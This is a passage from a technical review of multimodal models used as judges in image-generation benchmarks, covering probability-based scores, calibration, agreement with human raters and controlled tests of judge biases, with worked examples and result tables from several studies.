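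If an API doesn't provide log-probabilities, a benchmark can ask the judge to state its confidence as a percentage, or ask the same question many times and count the yeses. Thelwall and Yang tested the first approach on text. They had GPT-4o mini score 96,800 journal articles for quality and compared its scores with the average expert score of each article's university department. Asking for percentages made the agreement substantially worse, while weighting the possible scores by their token probabilities made it slightly better. Repeating the question avoids this problem but takes many calls. Even with 20 repeats, the estimate for a single question has a standard error of about 0.07 if the true probability of a yes is 0.9.

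### Identical verdicts and different averages

Suppose two judges give the same verdicts on 100 pictures from each of two generators. Judge A gives P("Yes") = 0.98 when it answers "yes" and 0.02 when it answers "no". Judge B gives 0.75 and 0.30.

| | "Yes" verdicts | Average from judge A | Average from judge B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generator 1 | 90 of 100 | 0.884 | 0.705 |
| Generator 2 | 30 of 100 | 0.308 | 0.435 |
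| Difference | 60 | 0.576 | 0.270 |

Replacing judge A with judge B would lower generator 1's score by 18 points and raise generator 2's by 13, cutting the gap between them by more than half, even though the pictures and verdicts would be the same. The ranking would not change, because each judge is equally confident about both generators.

The ranking can change if a judge's confidence depends on the generator. For example, a judge might be less confident about one generator's paintings than another's photographs. Out of 100 pictures from each, it might give the painting generator 80 yeses at 0.70 and the photograph generator 65 yeses at 0.98, with 0.02 for every "no". The painting generator would then score 0.56 and the photograph generator 0.64, even though the painting generator made 15 more correct pictures.

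Average scores can also seem too generous. The generator Stable Diffusion 2.1 had an average VQAScore of 0.78 on the simpler prompts of GenAI-Bench, a benchmark that Lin and colleagues introduced with VQAScore. People rated it 3.1 out of 5 on the same prompts, where 3 means that the picture "has several minor discrepancies". A strict judge ought to answer "no" for such a picture, so readers can't treat 0.78 as the share of pictures that match their prompts.

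### Soft-TIFA

Kamath and colleagues combine TIFA's separate questions with VQAScore's probabilities. For each question i, Soft-TIFA takes pᵢ, the judge's probability of the correct answer. It then averages the N probabilities for a picture in one of two ways:

Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) = (p₁ + p₂ + … + p_N) / N

Soft-TIFA (geometric) = (p₁ × p₂ × … × p_N)^(1/N)

In both versions, a generator's score is the ordinary average of its pictures' scores. Kamath and colleagues use the arithmetic version to estimate the share of atoms that are right, and the geometric version to estimate the share of pictures in which everything is right.

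For example, a picture has four atoms, and the judge gives the correct answers probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. Several scores are possible:

| Method | Score |
|---|---|
| Hard counting (three of four correct) | 0.75 |
| Arithmetic mean | 0.725 |
| Geometric mean | 0.62 |
| Product of the four probabilities | 0.15 |
| All or nothing | 0 |

The geometric mean penalises the weak atom more than the arithmetic mean does, but far less than an all-or-nothing rule. If the judge's errors on the four questions were independent and its probabilities accurate, the chance that the whole picture is right would be the product, 0.15. The geometric mean is the fourth root of that product, about 0.62. It works well as a graded penalty for mistakes but is not really an estimate of how often whole pictures are right.

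The geometric mean is also very sensitive to differences between tiny probabilities. Kamath and colleagues show an image for the prompt "four white bicycles in front of three plastic cows" in which both counts are wrong. Their judge gave a probability of 0.99 to each of the other five answers, 0.00000008 to "four" and 0.00000005 to "three". The arithmetic mean is 0.71 and the geometric mean is 0.01. If the judge had given "four" and "three" 0.01 each, it would still have been 99% confident that each count was wrong, and its verdicts would have been the same. The arithmetic mean would still be 0.71, but the geometric mean would be 0.27.

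### Agreement with human labels on GenEval 2

To test these methods, people marked every atom in pictures from eight generators, about 400 pictures per generator. One person labelled each picture, after a pilot in which three people all agreed on 91% of 200 items. A picture counted as correct only if all its atoms were correct. Kamath and colleagues then computed AUROC, the chance that a correct picture scores higher than an incorrect one, with four judges. The Qwen3-VL used here has 8 billion parameters.

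| Judge | TIFA | VQAScore | Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) | Soft-TIFA (geometric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL | 91.6% | 92.4% | 93.0% | 94.5% |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 90.0% | 88.1% | 91.7% | 93.0% |
| Qwen2-VL | 89.8% | 87.0% | 92.2% | 93.0% |
| GPT-4o | 86.6% | 91.2% | 88.4% | 90.6% |

The geometric version of Soft-TIFA did best with each of the three Qwen judges. Its results also varied less from judge to judge, by 1.5 points compared with 5.4 for VQAScore. VQAScore agreed less with people when the image generators were newer than the judge.

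In Meta's code, TIFA and Soft-TIFA use the same template questions. If the published figures come from that code, then using probabilities alone improved AUROC by 1.4 points with Qwen3-VL, and taking their geometric mean added another 1.5. The second gain is unsurprising, because a single mistake is enough for an image to be labeled a failure in the human data, and the geometric mean comes closer to that rule.

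With GPT-4o, VQAScore did slightly better. Kamath and colleagues note that it is unclear exactly what OpenAI's API returns as log-probabilities. The API's limit on how many alternatives it returns could have hurt Soft-TIFA especially, since Soft-TIFA needs the probability of a specific answer even when that probability is very low. But GPT-4o was also the worst of the four judges with plain TIFA, which doesn't need probabilities, so missing probabilities can't be the whole explanation.

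An AUROC of 94.5% is very good, but it only concerns the order of the pictures. The scores themselves were often far from the human ones:

| Generator | Atoms correct (people) | Soft-TIFA (arithmetic) | Whole pictures correct (people) | Soft-TIFA (geometric) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image | 84.4 | 82.8 | 31.0 | 44.6 |
| Qwen-Image | 82.0 | 80.8 | 26.8 | 33.8 |
| Bagel | 71.7 | 70.9 | 16.0 | 23.1 |
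| Flux.1-dev | 67.0 | 67.1 | 15.3 | 21.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 large | 67.8 | 69.7 | 14.3 | 22.8 |
| Stable Diffusion 3 medium | 64.5 | 66.3 | 14.0 | 21.3 |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 45.3 | 50.1 | 4.3 | 9.1 |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 33.7 | 40.8 | 2.5 | 5.2 |

The arithmetic scores are close to the human scores for the better generators and too high for the weakest. The best and worst generators are 50.7 points apart in the human scores and 42.0 points apart in the Soft-TIFA scores. A cautious judge, like judge B above, would compress the scores in this way, but wrong verdicts could also compress them.

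The geometric scores are too high for every generator, as expected from taking the root of a product. Gemini 2.5 Flash Image scored 44.6, although people found only 31.0% of its pictures fully correct. Soft-TIFA also overstated its lead over Qwen-Image, which was 10.8 points in the automatic scores but 4.2 in human judgments.

Flux.1-dev fell from fourth place to sixth. This drop is weaker evidence against the method than it seems, because the human scores of 15.3, 14.3 and 14.0 differ by only four or five pictures out of 400. Another sample of prompts could easily have reordered these three generators.

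Good averages can also hide large errors on one type of question. For verbs such as "chasing", Soft-TIFA gave the four best generators an average of 31.4, while people gave them 65.0. This barely affected the overall arithmetic scores, because few questions are about verbs. In a benchmark about actions, the same judge would score the generators much too low.

### Calibration

A judge is calibrated if its probabilities match how often it is right. Out of all the answers it gives with 90% confidence, 90% should be correct. Slyman, Tanjim and colleagues (2025), in *Calibrating MLLM-as-a-judge via Multimodal Bayesian Prompt Ensembles*, write this as

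P(y* = ŷ | f(ŷ | x) = p) = p

where x is the input, ŷ the judge's answer, y* the correct answer and f the judge's probability for its own answer.

If a judge's probabilities of "yes" are calibrated, their average over many pictures should equal the share of pictures whose correct answer is "yes". Judges A and B above averaged 0.884 and 0.705 on the same pictures, so at most one of them can be calibrated. AUROC doesn't measure calibration because it depends only on the order of the scores.

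The usual measure is the expected calibration error (ECE). It sorts answers into bins by confidence and averages the gap between confidence and accuracy across bins, weighted by the number of answers in each. Suppose a judge gives 100 answers at 0.95 confidence and 85 are right, and another 100 at 0.65 and 60 are right. The gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, so the ECE is 0.075.

Slyman and colleagues tried to improve the calibration of GPT-4o when it chooses the better of two pictures. Their method exploits the fact that GPT-4o's answers change with the wording of its instructions:

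1. They wrote 100 instructions that ask for the same judgment in different words, and used 5, 10 or 20 of them at a time. Some gave GPT-4o a role, such as a landscape artist or a photographer.
2. GPT-4o compared a few pairs of pictures, between 5 and 50, for which people's choices were known. It did this once with each instruction.
3. A clustering algorithm sorted pictures into groups by their CLIP embeddings, so that similar pictures ended up together.
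4. Within each group, instructions that had given people's choices a high probability received more weight. An extra term in the calculation discouraged putting all the weight on one instruction.

For a new pair, the final probability is a weighted average:

p(y | x) = Σ_z p(z | x) Σₐ w_za p(y | x, a)

Here a is an instruction, z is a group of pictures, p(z | x) is how strongly the new pictures belong to that group, and w_za is the instruction's weight within the group. The method is Bayesian in that it treats the best instruction as unknown and uses the labelled pairs to update how plausible each instruction is.

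Slyman and colleagues tested it on 14,400 pairs from HPSv2, a collection of human preferences between generated pictures. With ten instructions and 20 labelled pairs, the results were:

| Method | ECE | Agreement with people's choices |
|---|---|---|
| One random instruction | 0.260 | 66.7% |
| Best single instruction on the labelled pairs | 0.127 | 81.2% |
| Plain average of ten instructions | 0.142 | 80.4% |
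| Bayesian weights, no picture groups | 0.114 | 81.0% |
| Bayesian weights with picture groups | 0.091 | 82.0% |

Most of the improvement over a random instruction came from simple steps. Averaging ten instructions nearly halved the error and required no human labels. The full method reduced the error by about another third, and 20 instructions with 50 labelled pairs brought it to 0.076. The number of picture groups hardly mattered, with nearly identical results for 4 and 64.

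A second test used pairs of pictures made from the same prompt, showing people who differed in age, gender or background. Slyman and colleagues assumed that neither picture was better, so an unbiased judge should be 50% confident. GPT-4o's average confidence was 84% with one random instruction, 70% with the full method and 66% with the plain average. Some pictures may have been better than others, so 50% is not quite the right target, but 84% suggests serious overconfidence.

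The method needs ten requests for every comparison and a judge that supplies probabilities. It also calibrates GPT-4o's choices between two pictures, which partly depend on taste. A judge with a low error on that task could still be badly calibrated when asked whether a picture shows four bicycles, so a benchmark that uses VQAScore or Soft-TIFA would need to check its judge's probabilities against human answers to its own questions.

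## Comparisons of judges with human raters

Benchmark developers check how often a judge is right by having people label the same images and comparing the answers. They can measure agreement on single questions, whole images or the ranking of generators, and the results can differ widely for the same judge.

If a judge agreed with human raters on 94.5% of questions and its errors were independent, it would match them on all six questions for only 71% of pictures with six questions each (0.945⁶). Agreement on whether a whole picture passes would be somewhat higher under an all-or-nothing rule, because a picture with two real faults still fails if the judge detects only one.

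Random errors affect a judge's rankings less than its scores. Suppose people pass 800 of 1,000 pictures from one generator and 700 of 1,000 from another, and a judge gets one verdict in five wrong at random. The judge would pass about 680 and 620 pictures. Both scores would be much too low, and the gap would shrink from 100 pictures to 60, but the ranking would be right. The ranking is reliable only if the judge's error rates are the same for both generators.

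### Early tests

Zhang, Lu and colleagues (2023), in *GPT-4V(ision) as a Generalist Evaluator for Vision-Language Tasks*, gave GPT-4 Vision 70 prompts, each with two generated pictures, and compared its choices with those of people who had marked the better picture in each pair. GPT-4 Vision agreed with them on 52.9% of the pairs when it compared the pictures side by side and on 51.4% when it scored each picture separately, a difference of one pair. The paper gives 33% as the chance level because GPT-4 Vision could also declare a tie, but picking one of the two pictures at random would match the human choice half the time on average.

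The same model did much better on captions, agreeing with people on 95% of pairs when it compared two captions side by side. The caption errors were easier to spot because Zhang and colleagues had made the bad captions by altering good ones, for example by changing "The Prince of Egypt" to "The Prince of China".

In *MJ-BENCH*, Chen, Du and colleagues (2024) tested 21 judges on pairs of pictures that people had checked. Asked which picture better matched the prompt, Google's Gemini Ultra chose correctly for 67.2% of the pairs, GPT-4 Vision for 66.1% and GPT-4o for 61.5%. GPT-4o reached 97.6% on pairs in which one picture was blurred or distorted. On unsafe pictures, it often rated both pictures equally, and its accuracy was 35.3% with ties counted as errors and 100% with ties left out.

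### Agreement on questions and whole pictures

Judges have improved a lot since then. Yu and colleagues compared Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview with human labels on 480 *KnowVis* pictures from six generators, each made from a different prompt. Gemini gave the same answer as people on 94.51% of the questions and the same verdict on 88.12% of the pictures.

Because most of the answers were passes, precision and recall give a better idea of how well Gemini finds faults. Precision is the share of the faults flagged by the judge that people also marked, and recall is the share of the faults marked by people that the judge flagged. On single questions, Gemini had a precision of 92.07% and a recall of 80.22%. On whole pictures, the figures were 95.11% and 85.19%. Together with the 88.12% agreement, they are enough to work out the underlying counts:

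| | People passed the picture | People failed the picture |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini passed it | 170 | 44 |
| Gemini failed it | 13 | 253 |

Gemini passed 44 pictures that people failed and failed 13 that people passed. These errors only partly cancel out, so its overall pass rate was 44.6%, compared with 38.1% for people. A benchmark score based on its verdicts would be 6.5 percentage points too high.

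Gemini tended to wrongly accept a picture that contained one correct instance of an object, even if there were incorrect duplicates beside it. It also confused directions. When asked whether a bride had her back to a group of women, it answered yes because she had her back to the viewer. It was often too strict about writing in pictures. For example, it marked gibberish lettering on a nautical chart as a fault, while the human reviewers regarded the lettering as decoration. Agreement fell to 89.28% on questions about relations between objects.

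Gemini also received notes on what to look for with many questions, such as the features that distinguish a Japanese shrine gate from a Chinese archway, and reference photographs with some. Without the notes, the photographs and the labels for the area of knowledge, agreement on questions fell to 92.49%, precision to 85.21% and recall to 76.89%. The agreement figures therefore apply to the whole procedure, and another benchmark that uses Gemini without such notes shouldn't be expected to match them. Yu and colleagues had also used half of the 480 cases to refine the judge's instructions, which may have raised the figures a little.

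Agreement was even higher on 50 cases from the more open-ended part of *KnowVis*, at 98.41% of the required questions. This figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many of the answers were faults.

### Agreement among people

In a smaller *KnowVis* study, five annotators each answered 288 questions about 50 pictures. They were unanimous on 82.6% of the questions and split three to two on 7.3%. Based on the published votes, the average annotator agreed with the majority 95.1% of the time, barely above Gemini's 94.5%.

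The average annotator marked 92% of the faults that the majority marked, while Gemini marked 80%. Annotators also marked faults on about 4% of the questions that the majority passed, compared with about 2% for Gemini. Gemini is therefore more lenient than a typical person, even though its overall agreement is about the same. The comparison is slightly unfair to Gemini because each annotator's own vote counts towards the majority. Gemini's figures also come from the larger set of 480 pictures.

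In *MDMR-Bench*, the judges were much further from human performance. Zheng and colleagues collected 5,924 checklist decisions on 800 pictures. Two of the generators were strong (Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0) and two were weaker (FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-Edit). Five people answered each question without knowing which generator had made the picture, and the majority answer became the human label. Four judges then answered the same questions:

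| Judge | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Pearson correlation | Spearman's rho |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3-Pro | 0.853 | 0.642 | 0.643 | 0.862 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.854 | 0.618 | 0.621 | 0.834 |
| Doubao-1.8 | 0.849 | 0.617 | 0.617 | 0.784 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 0.800 | 0.472 | 0.475 | 0.725 |

The first three judges are too close to separate by raw agreement. GPT-5.4 leads Gemini-3-Pro by about six answers out of 5,924. The open-weight Qwen3-VL-32B is clearly behind, disagreeing with people on one question in five.

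The five annotators had a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.88, which implies that any two of them gave the same answer on roughly 95% of the questions. The best judges agreed with the human majority on only 85%, so unclear questions can't explain most of their disagreements with people. The task is probably harder for a judge than *KnowVis*, because the judge has to compare each picture with several reference pictures without notes on what to look for.

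### Agreement on rankings

The Spearman correlations in the table are much higher than the Pearson correlations. The two would be identical for yes-or-no answers, which have only two ranks. The Spearman figures must therefore come from data with more than two values, most likely the scores of whole images.

The choice of generators probably also raised the correlation. In the main *MDMR-Bench* results, Nano Banana Pro and Seedream 5.0 scored 85.1 and 78.8, while FLUX.2 and Qwen-Image-Edit scored 51.3 and 49.9. A judge that could only tell the strong generators from the weak ones would achieve a good part of the correlation.

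Li, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Qwen-Image-Bench*, trained a judge for their benchmark, starting from Alibaba's Qwen3.6-27B and using more than 130,000 prompt-picture pairs. Eighty annotators with art-school degrees had labelled the pictures, at least three people per picture, without knowing which generator made them. The judge grades each picture "fail", "pass" or "excel" on up to 56 criteria, such as anatomy and the accuracy of written text. The benchmark converts these grades to 0, 60 and 100 points and averages them in several steps.

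To test the judge, senior experts rated images from 18 generators on a scale of 1 to 10. The judge's overall ranking had a Spearman's rho of 0.92 with the experts' ranking for Chinese prompts and 0.90 for English ones. In the five areas that make up the overall score, such as aesthetics and creative generation, rho ranged from 0.86 to 0.92.

These are very high correlations, but they mostly reflect agreement about which generators are very good or very bad. With Chinese prompts, the judge and the experts chose the same seven generators for the top places and the same three for the bottom. They disagreed much more about the eight in between:

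| Generator | Judge's place | Experts' place |
|---|---|---|
| Seedream 4.0 | 8 | 10 |
| FLUX 2 Max | 9 | 13 |
| FLUX 2 Pro | 10 | 14 |
| GPT Image 1 | 11 | 9 |
| Qwen Image 2512 | 12 | 8 |
| Imagen 4.0 Ultra | 13 | 11 |
| HunyuanImage 3.0 | 14 | 15 |
| Imagen 4.0 | 15 | 12 |

Among these eight generators, rho is only 0.17. The experts did rate them differently, giving Qwen Image 2512 an average of 5.45 and FLUX 2 Max 4.49, but the judge put FLUX 2 Max ahead, by 55.3 to 52.1. The judge would therefore be very little help in choosing between two generators in the middle of this ranking.

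A large disagreement in scores can also change the ranking only slightly. The experts gave Nano Banana Pro 8.63 and GPT Image 1.5 7.43, one of the largest gaps between neighbours in their ranking. The judge gave them 59.45 and 59.65 respectively. In Spearman's rho, this counts only as two generators swapping adjacent places, which hardly lowers the coefficient.

Yu and colleagues also compared pass rates with human ones in three broad areas of knowledge. Gemini's pass rates had a rho of 0.88 to 0.95, while VQAScore reached at most 0.25. This doesn't prove that probabilities are a bad way to score pictures, because Yu and colleagues ran VQAScore with a small version of CLIP-FlanT5 that fitted into a laptop's memory. VQAScore also checks pictures only against the prompt, and *KnowVis* prompts often leave out the fact that the picture has to get right.

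### How missed faults change a score

Precision and recall can be used to estimate how many faults a generator really has:

true fault rate = flagged rate × precision / recall

If a judge with Gemini's precision (0.9207) and recall (0.8022) on *KnowVis* questions flagged 20% of a generator's answers as faults, the true fault rate would be 0.20 × 0.9207 / 0.8022, or about 23%. The generator would score 80%, but the correct score would be about 77%.

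If the judge misses the same share of every generator's faults, the ranking does not change. The table shows two generators with 1,000 answers each. People mark 200 of the first generator's answers as faults and 230 of the second's. The judge also wrongly flags 1.8% of the correct answers, the rate implied by the *KnowVis* figures.

| | Generator 1 | Generator 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Score from people | 80.0% | 77.0% |
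| Judge catches 80% of both generators' faults | 82.6% | 80.2% |
| Judge catches 85% of generator 1's faults and 70% of generator 2's | 81.6% | 82.5% |

With equal recall, both scores are too high and the gap narrows from 3.0 points to 2.4. With unequal recall, generator 2 scores higher even though it makes more mistakes. The generators would tie if recall were 80% for generator 1 and 70% for generator 2.

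Unequal recall is plausible because generators fail in different ways. Gemini often overlooks duplicates, so it would miss more faults from a generator that tends to draw one object too many than from one that tends to draw the wrong object. Recall may also vary within a single generator's results. If a generator draws people poorly and text well, a judge that is lenient about anatomy and strict about lettering would misrepresent the generator's strengths.

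The calculation assumes that the human labels are correct and that the judge performs as well on the new pictures as on those in the human study. It also assumes that precision stays the same, which is unlikely when the fault rate changes. A generator with fewer faults has more correct answers for the judge to flag by mistake, so a larger share of the flags will be false alarms.

### Small samples and new generators

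Most human studies are too small to measure recall separately for each generator. The 480 *KnowVis* pictures include about 80 from each of six generators, and people failed about 50 of those 80 on average. With 50 failed pictures, an estimated recall of 85% has a margin of error of about ten points. But if people failed 60% of one generator's pictures and 63% of another's, a difference in recall of only about four points would be enough to cancel the better generator's lead.

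Yu and colleagues corrected Gemini's errors by hand for 50 pictures from five generators, and the generators ranked second and third swapped places. If they divided the pictures evenly, each generator had only ten, and a single picture could change its score by ten points. Neither the swap nor the unchanged ranks of the other three generators is therefore strong evidence of how Gemini's errors affect the ranking.

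*MDMR-Bench* has more pictures, but its checklists have about 30 questions each, so labelling all 800 pictures in full would have taken about 24,000 decisions. People made 5,924, about a quarter of that. In *Qwen-Image-Bench*, the sample size for the ranking is the number of generators, which is only 18, so a rho of 0.92 has a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.79 to 0.97.

Human studies also go out of date quickly. GPT-Image-2 leads the main *MDMR-Bench* ranking with 88.8, but it was not one of the four generators in the human study, so it is unknown how well the judge agrees with people on its pictures. Faults in better pictures are probably harder to see, so the judge's recall may be lower for them.

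If a new generator made fewer errors, a smaller share of the judge's flags would be correct, even if recall stayed at 80% and the false-alarm rate at 1.8%. For example, if the generator got 50 of 1,000 answers wrong, the judge would catch 40 of these faults and wrongly flag 17 correct answers, so precision would fall from 92% to about 70%. Applying the old precision and recall to the 57 flagged answers would give an estimate of 65 faults instead of the true 50.

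## Controlled tests of what a judge responds to

A judge can agree with people while responding to the wrong feature of a picture. Suppose the generators that count objects correctly also tend to make sharper pictures. A judge that responded only to sharpness would then agree with people fairly often about counts, and a comparison with human labels wouldn't reveal the problem. A controlled test can reveal it by changing one feature of the picture, question or prompt and keeping everything else the same. For example, adding a fourth dog to a correct picture of three dogs should lower the score, while mirroring the picture should leave the score unchanged unless the prompt mentions left or right.

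These tests need two precautions. In *Do MLLM Judges Judge the Edit?*, Huang, Song and Chen (2026) took both when testing judges of edited photographs. They checked that their changes did not affect the quality of the edit, since otherwise a lower score might be correct. They also had each judge rate unchanged pictures twice. Ratings from OpenAI's GPT-5.5 moved by about one point out of ten between the two attempts, so a one-point shift after a change would be weak evidence that the judge had responded to it.

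A judge's agreement with people poorly predicted its performance on the other tests. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model, had the highest agreement with people of the five judges but ranked third at keeping its choice between two edits when the edits swapped places.

### Missing and mismatched evidence

*MM-JudgeBias* (Lee, Park and Im, 2026) tested whether judges use all the evidence they receive. Each of its 1,804 items has a question and a written answer, which the judge rates from 1 to 10, and all but a small text-only set also include a picture. The tasks cover perception (287 items), information extraction (634), knowledge (346) and reasoning (537), but none involves image generation.

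The pictures come from 29 existing benchmarks and include photographs, charts, documents and app screens. Lee and colleagues built most of the items in four steps:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote three questions about each picture and ranked them. The questions were meant to require both the picture and the text.
2. Twelve people chose the best question for each picture. They rejected it if it contradicted the picture, could be answered without it, was unanswerable or strayed from the intended subject.
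3. Three models of different strengths wrote the answers, so that their quality would vary.
4. The researchers altered the picture or the question in one of nine ways, with about 200 items for each, and left the answer unchanged.

Five of the alterations remove or replace evidence, so the rating should fall from its original value y to a lower value ŷ. Bias-Deviation (BD) measures how much of the possible drop occurs:

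BD = average of max(y − ŷ, 0) / (y − 1)

A fall from 9 to 5 gives 4/8, or 0.5. The other four alterations shouldn't matter, and Bias-Conformity (BC) measures how stable the rating is:

BC = average of 1 − |y − ŷ| / max(y − 1, 10 − y)

A change from 9 to 8 gives 1 − 1/8, or 0.875. Higher values are better for both measures. The table shows BD for two of the judges and the average across all 26. Lee and colleagues ran four of the 26 both with and without reasoning.

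| Alteration | Average | Gemini 3 Pro | GPT-5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black picture | 0.287 | 0.912 | 0.192 |
| No question | 0.317 | 0.278 | 0.211 |
| Black picture and no question | 0.547 | 0.988 | 0.200 |
| Unrelated picture | 0.516 | 0.955 | 0.296 |
| Unrelated question | 0.976 | 0.982 | 1.000 |

Nearly every judge detected when an answer belonged to a different question, but most were much worse at detecting a wrong or missing picture. A BD of 0.287 means that an answer that scored 9 with its picture would still score about 6.7 with a black rectangle in the picture's place. Gemini 3 Pro was a clear exception, although it often failed to detect a missing question.

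A judge that isn't shown the question can sometimes justify a high rating, because the answer may make the question obvious. For example, one answer in the benchmark states the size on a particular shirt's tag, which the judge can still check against the picture.

The judges also had to give a number even when they had too little information. When Lee and colleagues let GPT-5 mini decline, it declined 87% of the items with neither picture nor question, but only 9% of those with a black picture. Being forced to answer therefore explains much of the problem when both picture and question are missing, but very little of the problem with black pictures. Clearer instructions helped more. When GPT-5 mini had to inspect the question, picture and answer separately, its BD for black pictures rose from 0.11 to 0.37.

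The evidence on harmless changes is weaker. The average BC was between 0.835 and 0.905 for the four alterations, but the judges' ratings also varied between repeat runs, with an average variance of 0.8. If that is the variance of a single item's rating, two ratings of the same unaltered item would differ by about one point, and this variation alone would give a BC of roughly 0.8 to 0.9.

A judge that ignored the picture would be useless in an image-generation benchmark, since it would pass any picture with a plausible prompt. But this problem is probably less severe there than in grading written answers, because a judge can check the reasoning in a written answer without the picture, whereas it has only the picture to help it answer "is there a motorcycle?"

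### Typical pictures that break the prompt

Roy, Bhatia and Eger (2026) ran a controlled test on generated pictures in *Prototypicality Bias Reveals Blindspots in Multimodal Evaluation Metrics*. In one example, the prompt describes an animal beside a pond, with a single small branch in the background. The correct picture shows a cockroach and one branch, while the incorrect one shows a cat, a more typical animal, but gets the branch wrong. The benchmark has 45,400 such pairs. Two automatic measures of visual quality gave the correct and incorrect pictures nearly identical average scores.

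Several kinds of automatic scoring, including language models as judges, often rated the typical but incorrect picture above the correct one, while people were better at choosing the correct one. The cause is uncertain because each pair differs in two ways. A judge might choose the cat because it is biased towards typical animals or because it misses the branch. Some pairs may also be mislabelled. Two models decided which pictures matched their descriptions, and a human checker disagreed with 14% of the decisions in a sample of 900.

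### Which attributes drive preferences

People also care about things the prompt doesn't mention, such as whether a hand looks right. In *What Makes a Good Generated Image?*, Parthasarathy, Collins and Stephenson (2025) asked more than 40 AI researchers to compare pairs of pictures made from the same prompt. Each researcher rated about 30 pairs on a five-point scale for overall quality and six attributes: aesthetics, visual artifacts, anatomy, composition (the number and position of objects), whether the requested objects were present, and style. GPT-4o and several other models rated the same pairs.

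GPT-4o's overall ratings had a Pearson correlation of 0.46 with people's. Among the attributes, the correlation was highest for objects (0.50) and lowest for style (0.34). College students' ratings of some of the pairs had correlations of 0.75 to 0.88 with the researchers', so GPT-4o agreed with people much less than people agreed with each other.

People's overall preferences were closely related to every attribute except the presence of the requested objects, and aesthetics mattered a great deal. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's overall ratings depended heavily on the objects. GPT-4o's depended heavily on aesthetics, as people's did, but its ratings of the six attributes were largely unrelated to one another, whereas people's ratings of some attributes, such as composition and objects, were correlated.

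Parthasarathy and colleagues conclude that models and people judge pictures differently, but the procedure may explain part of the difference. People rated all the attributes on one screen, so liking a picture overall could have raised their marks for every attribute. The models rated each attribute in response to a separate prompt.

The pairs also differed in many ways at once, so the researchers made new pictures to test attributes separately. For anatomy, they rendered 3D human bodies, half of them with joints bent in impossible ways, and asked the judge whether each body was possible. For composition, they placed one household object above, below or beside another and asked whether the picture matched a stated direction. For style, they generated pictures in six styles, such as anime and realism, and asked whether each picture matched a stated style.

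| Test | Human evaluator | GPT-4o | Best model trained for the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anatomy | 78.2% | 51.6% | 57.6% |
| Composition | 99% | 75.2% | 91.2% |
| Style | 79% | 61.8% | 81.8% |

GPT-4o did no better than guessing at judging anatomy, and training hardly helped. The models often rejected natural but energetic poses, such as a person kicking a ball. Asking them to estimate the joint angles first didn't help either, and accuracies were between 46% and 54%.

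A benchmark that used one of these models to check anatomy would have produced almost meaningless scores. However, the models tested all date from 2024, and newer ones may do much better. The test also used plain computer renderings with bent joints, so it doesn't cover more familiar faults of image generators, such as extra fingers.

### Tools for inspecting parts of a picture

A judge may also miss a fault because it looks at the whole picture at once. *A Unified Agentic Framework for Evaluating Conditional Image Generation* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) gives several examples of images that GPT-4o scored high and people scored low. In one example, the task was to add water and flowers to a bathtub. The edited picture contained a second tub, but GPT-4o gave it 8 out of 10 for leaving the rest of the scene unchanged.

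Their system, CIGEval, splits the evaluation into narrower questions and gives GPT-4o tools to answer them. One tool locates an object, another darkens everything around it, a third finds the pixels that differ between two pictures, and a fourth lists the objects and their attributes. With the list of objects, GPT-4o detected the extra tub and lowered the score to 2. The lowest score on any question becomes the final score, so high scores on other questions can't offset a serious fault.

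These examples don't show how common such errors are, but Wang and colleagues also tested CIGEval on 4,801 pictures that people had rated. The table lists Spearman correlations with human ratings. The human figures are correlations between raters.

| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with CIGEval | Human raters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picture from a text prompt | 0.499 | 0.503 | 0.504 |
| Replacing an object with one from another picture | 0.480 | 0.519 | 0.489 |
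| Combining two objects from other pictures | 0.452 | 0.493 | 0.593 |
| Average of all seven tasks | 0.446 | 0.463 | 0.470 |

The tools made a negligible difference for ordinary text prompts, where GPT-4o already agreed with people about as well as people agree with each other. They were more useful when the judge had to compare several pictures. They also helped a weaker judge, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, much more, raising its average from 0.252 to 0.378.

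It's less clear which part of CIGEval produced the improvement. In a smaller test with 50 pictures per task, removing the tool that locates objects lowered the correlation from 0.726 to 0.638. That drop is about five times the whole improvement in the main test, so the size of the effect seems to depend heavily on the sample.

### From a shifted score to a changed ranking

Superficial changes to a picture, unrelated to the prompt, can also raise a judge's score, according to earlier work that Huang and colleagues review. But like missed faults, this weakness changes a ranking only if it affects some generators more than others.

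For example, generator A deserves 80 points and generator B deserves 79, and the judge gives five extra points to any picture with an irrelevant feature. If 30% of each generator's pictures have the feature, both average scores rise by 1.5 points and A stays ahead. If 10% of A's pictures and 40% of B's have it, A scores 80.5 and B scores 81. B takes the lead whenever its share exceeds A's by more than 20 percentage points. A controlled test can measure the five extra points, but not how often each generator's pictures have the feature.

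Agarwal, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *Do Image-Text Metrics Respect Semantic Invariances?*, tried to estimate how changes that people considered harmless affect the rankings produced by caption-scoring methods. These changes shifted scores by about 6–9%. For two simulated captioning systems whose average scores were 0.7% apart, the order flipped in up to about 37% of cases, counted on individual pictures. A ranking based on the average of thousands of pictures would change much less often.

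When a judge chooses the best of several pictures, the other pictures can also affect its choice. In *One Worse Image Flips the Winner*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues (2026) showed open-weight judges three good pictures for a prompt, then added a fourth that the judge itself ranked below the top two. They tried up to 50 different fourth pictures for each set. With Qwen3-VL-8B, the winner depended on which one they added in 40.1% of the sets, compared with 9.0% when the fourth pictures were 50 near-identical copies of a single picture. The difference was between 22 and 31 percentage points for all five judges.

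Trying 50 pictures makes it much easier to find one that changes the winner, and adding a single picture had about the same effect as adding a grey square. The problem almost disappeared when the judges compared two pictures at a time, in both orders. It doesn't arise with checklist scoring if the judge sees only one generated picture at a time.

None of these studies measured how often any of these weaknesses changes a published ranking of image generators. To do that, researchers would have to count the relevant feature in each generator's pictures, remove its effect on the scores and rank the generators again.

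## Same images, different judge

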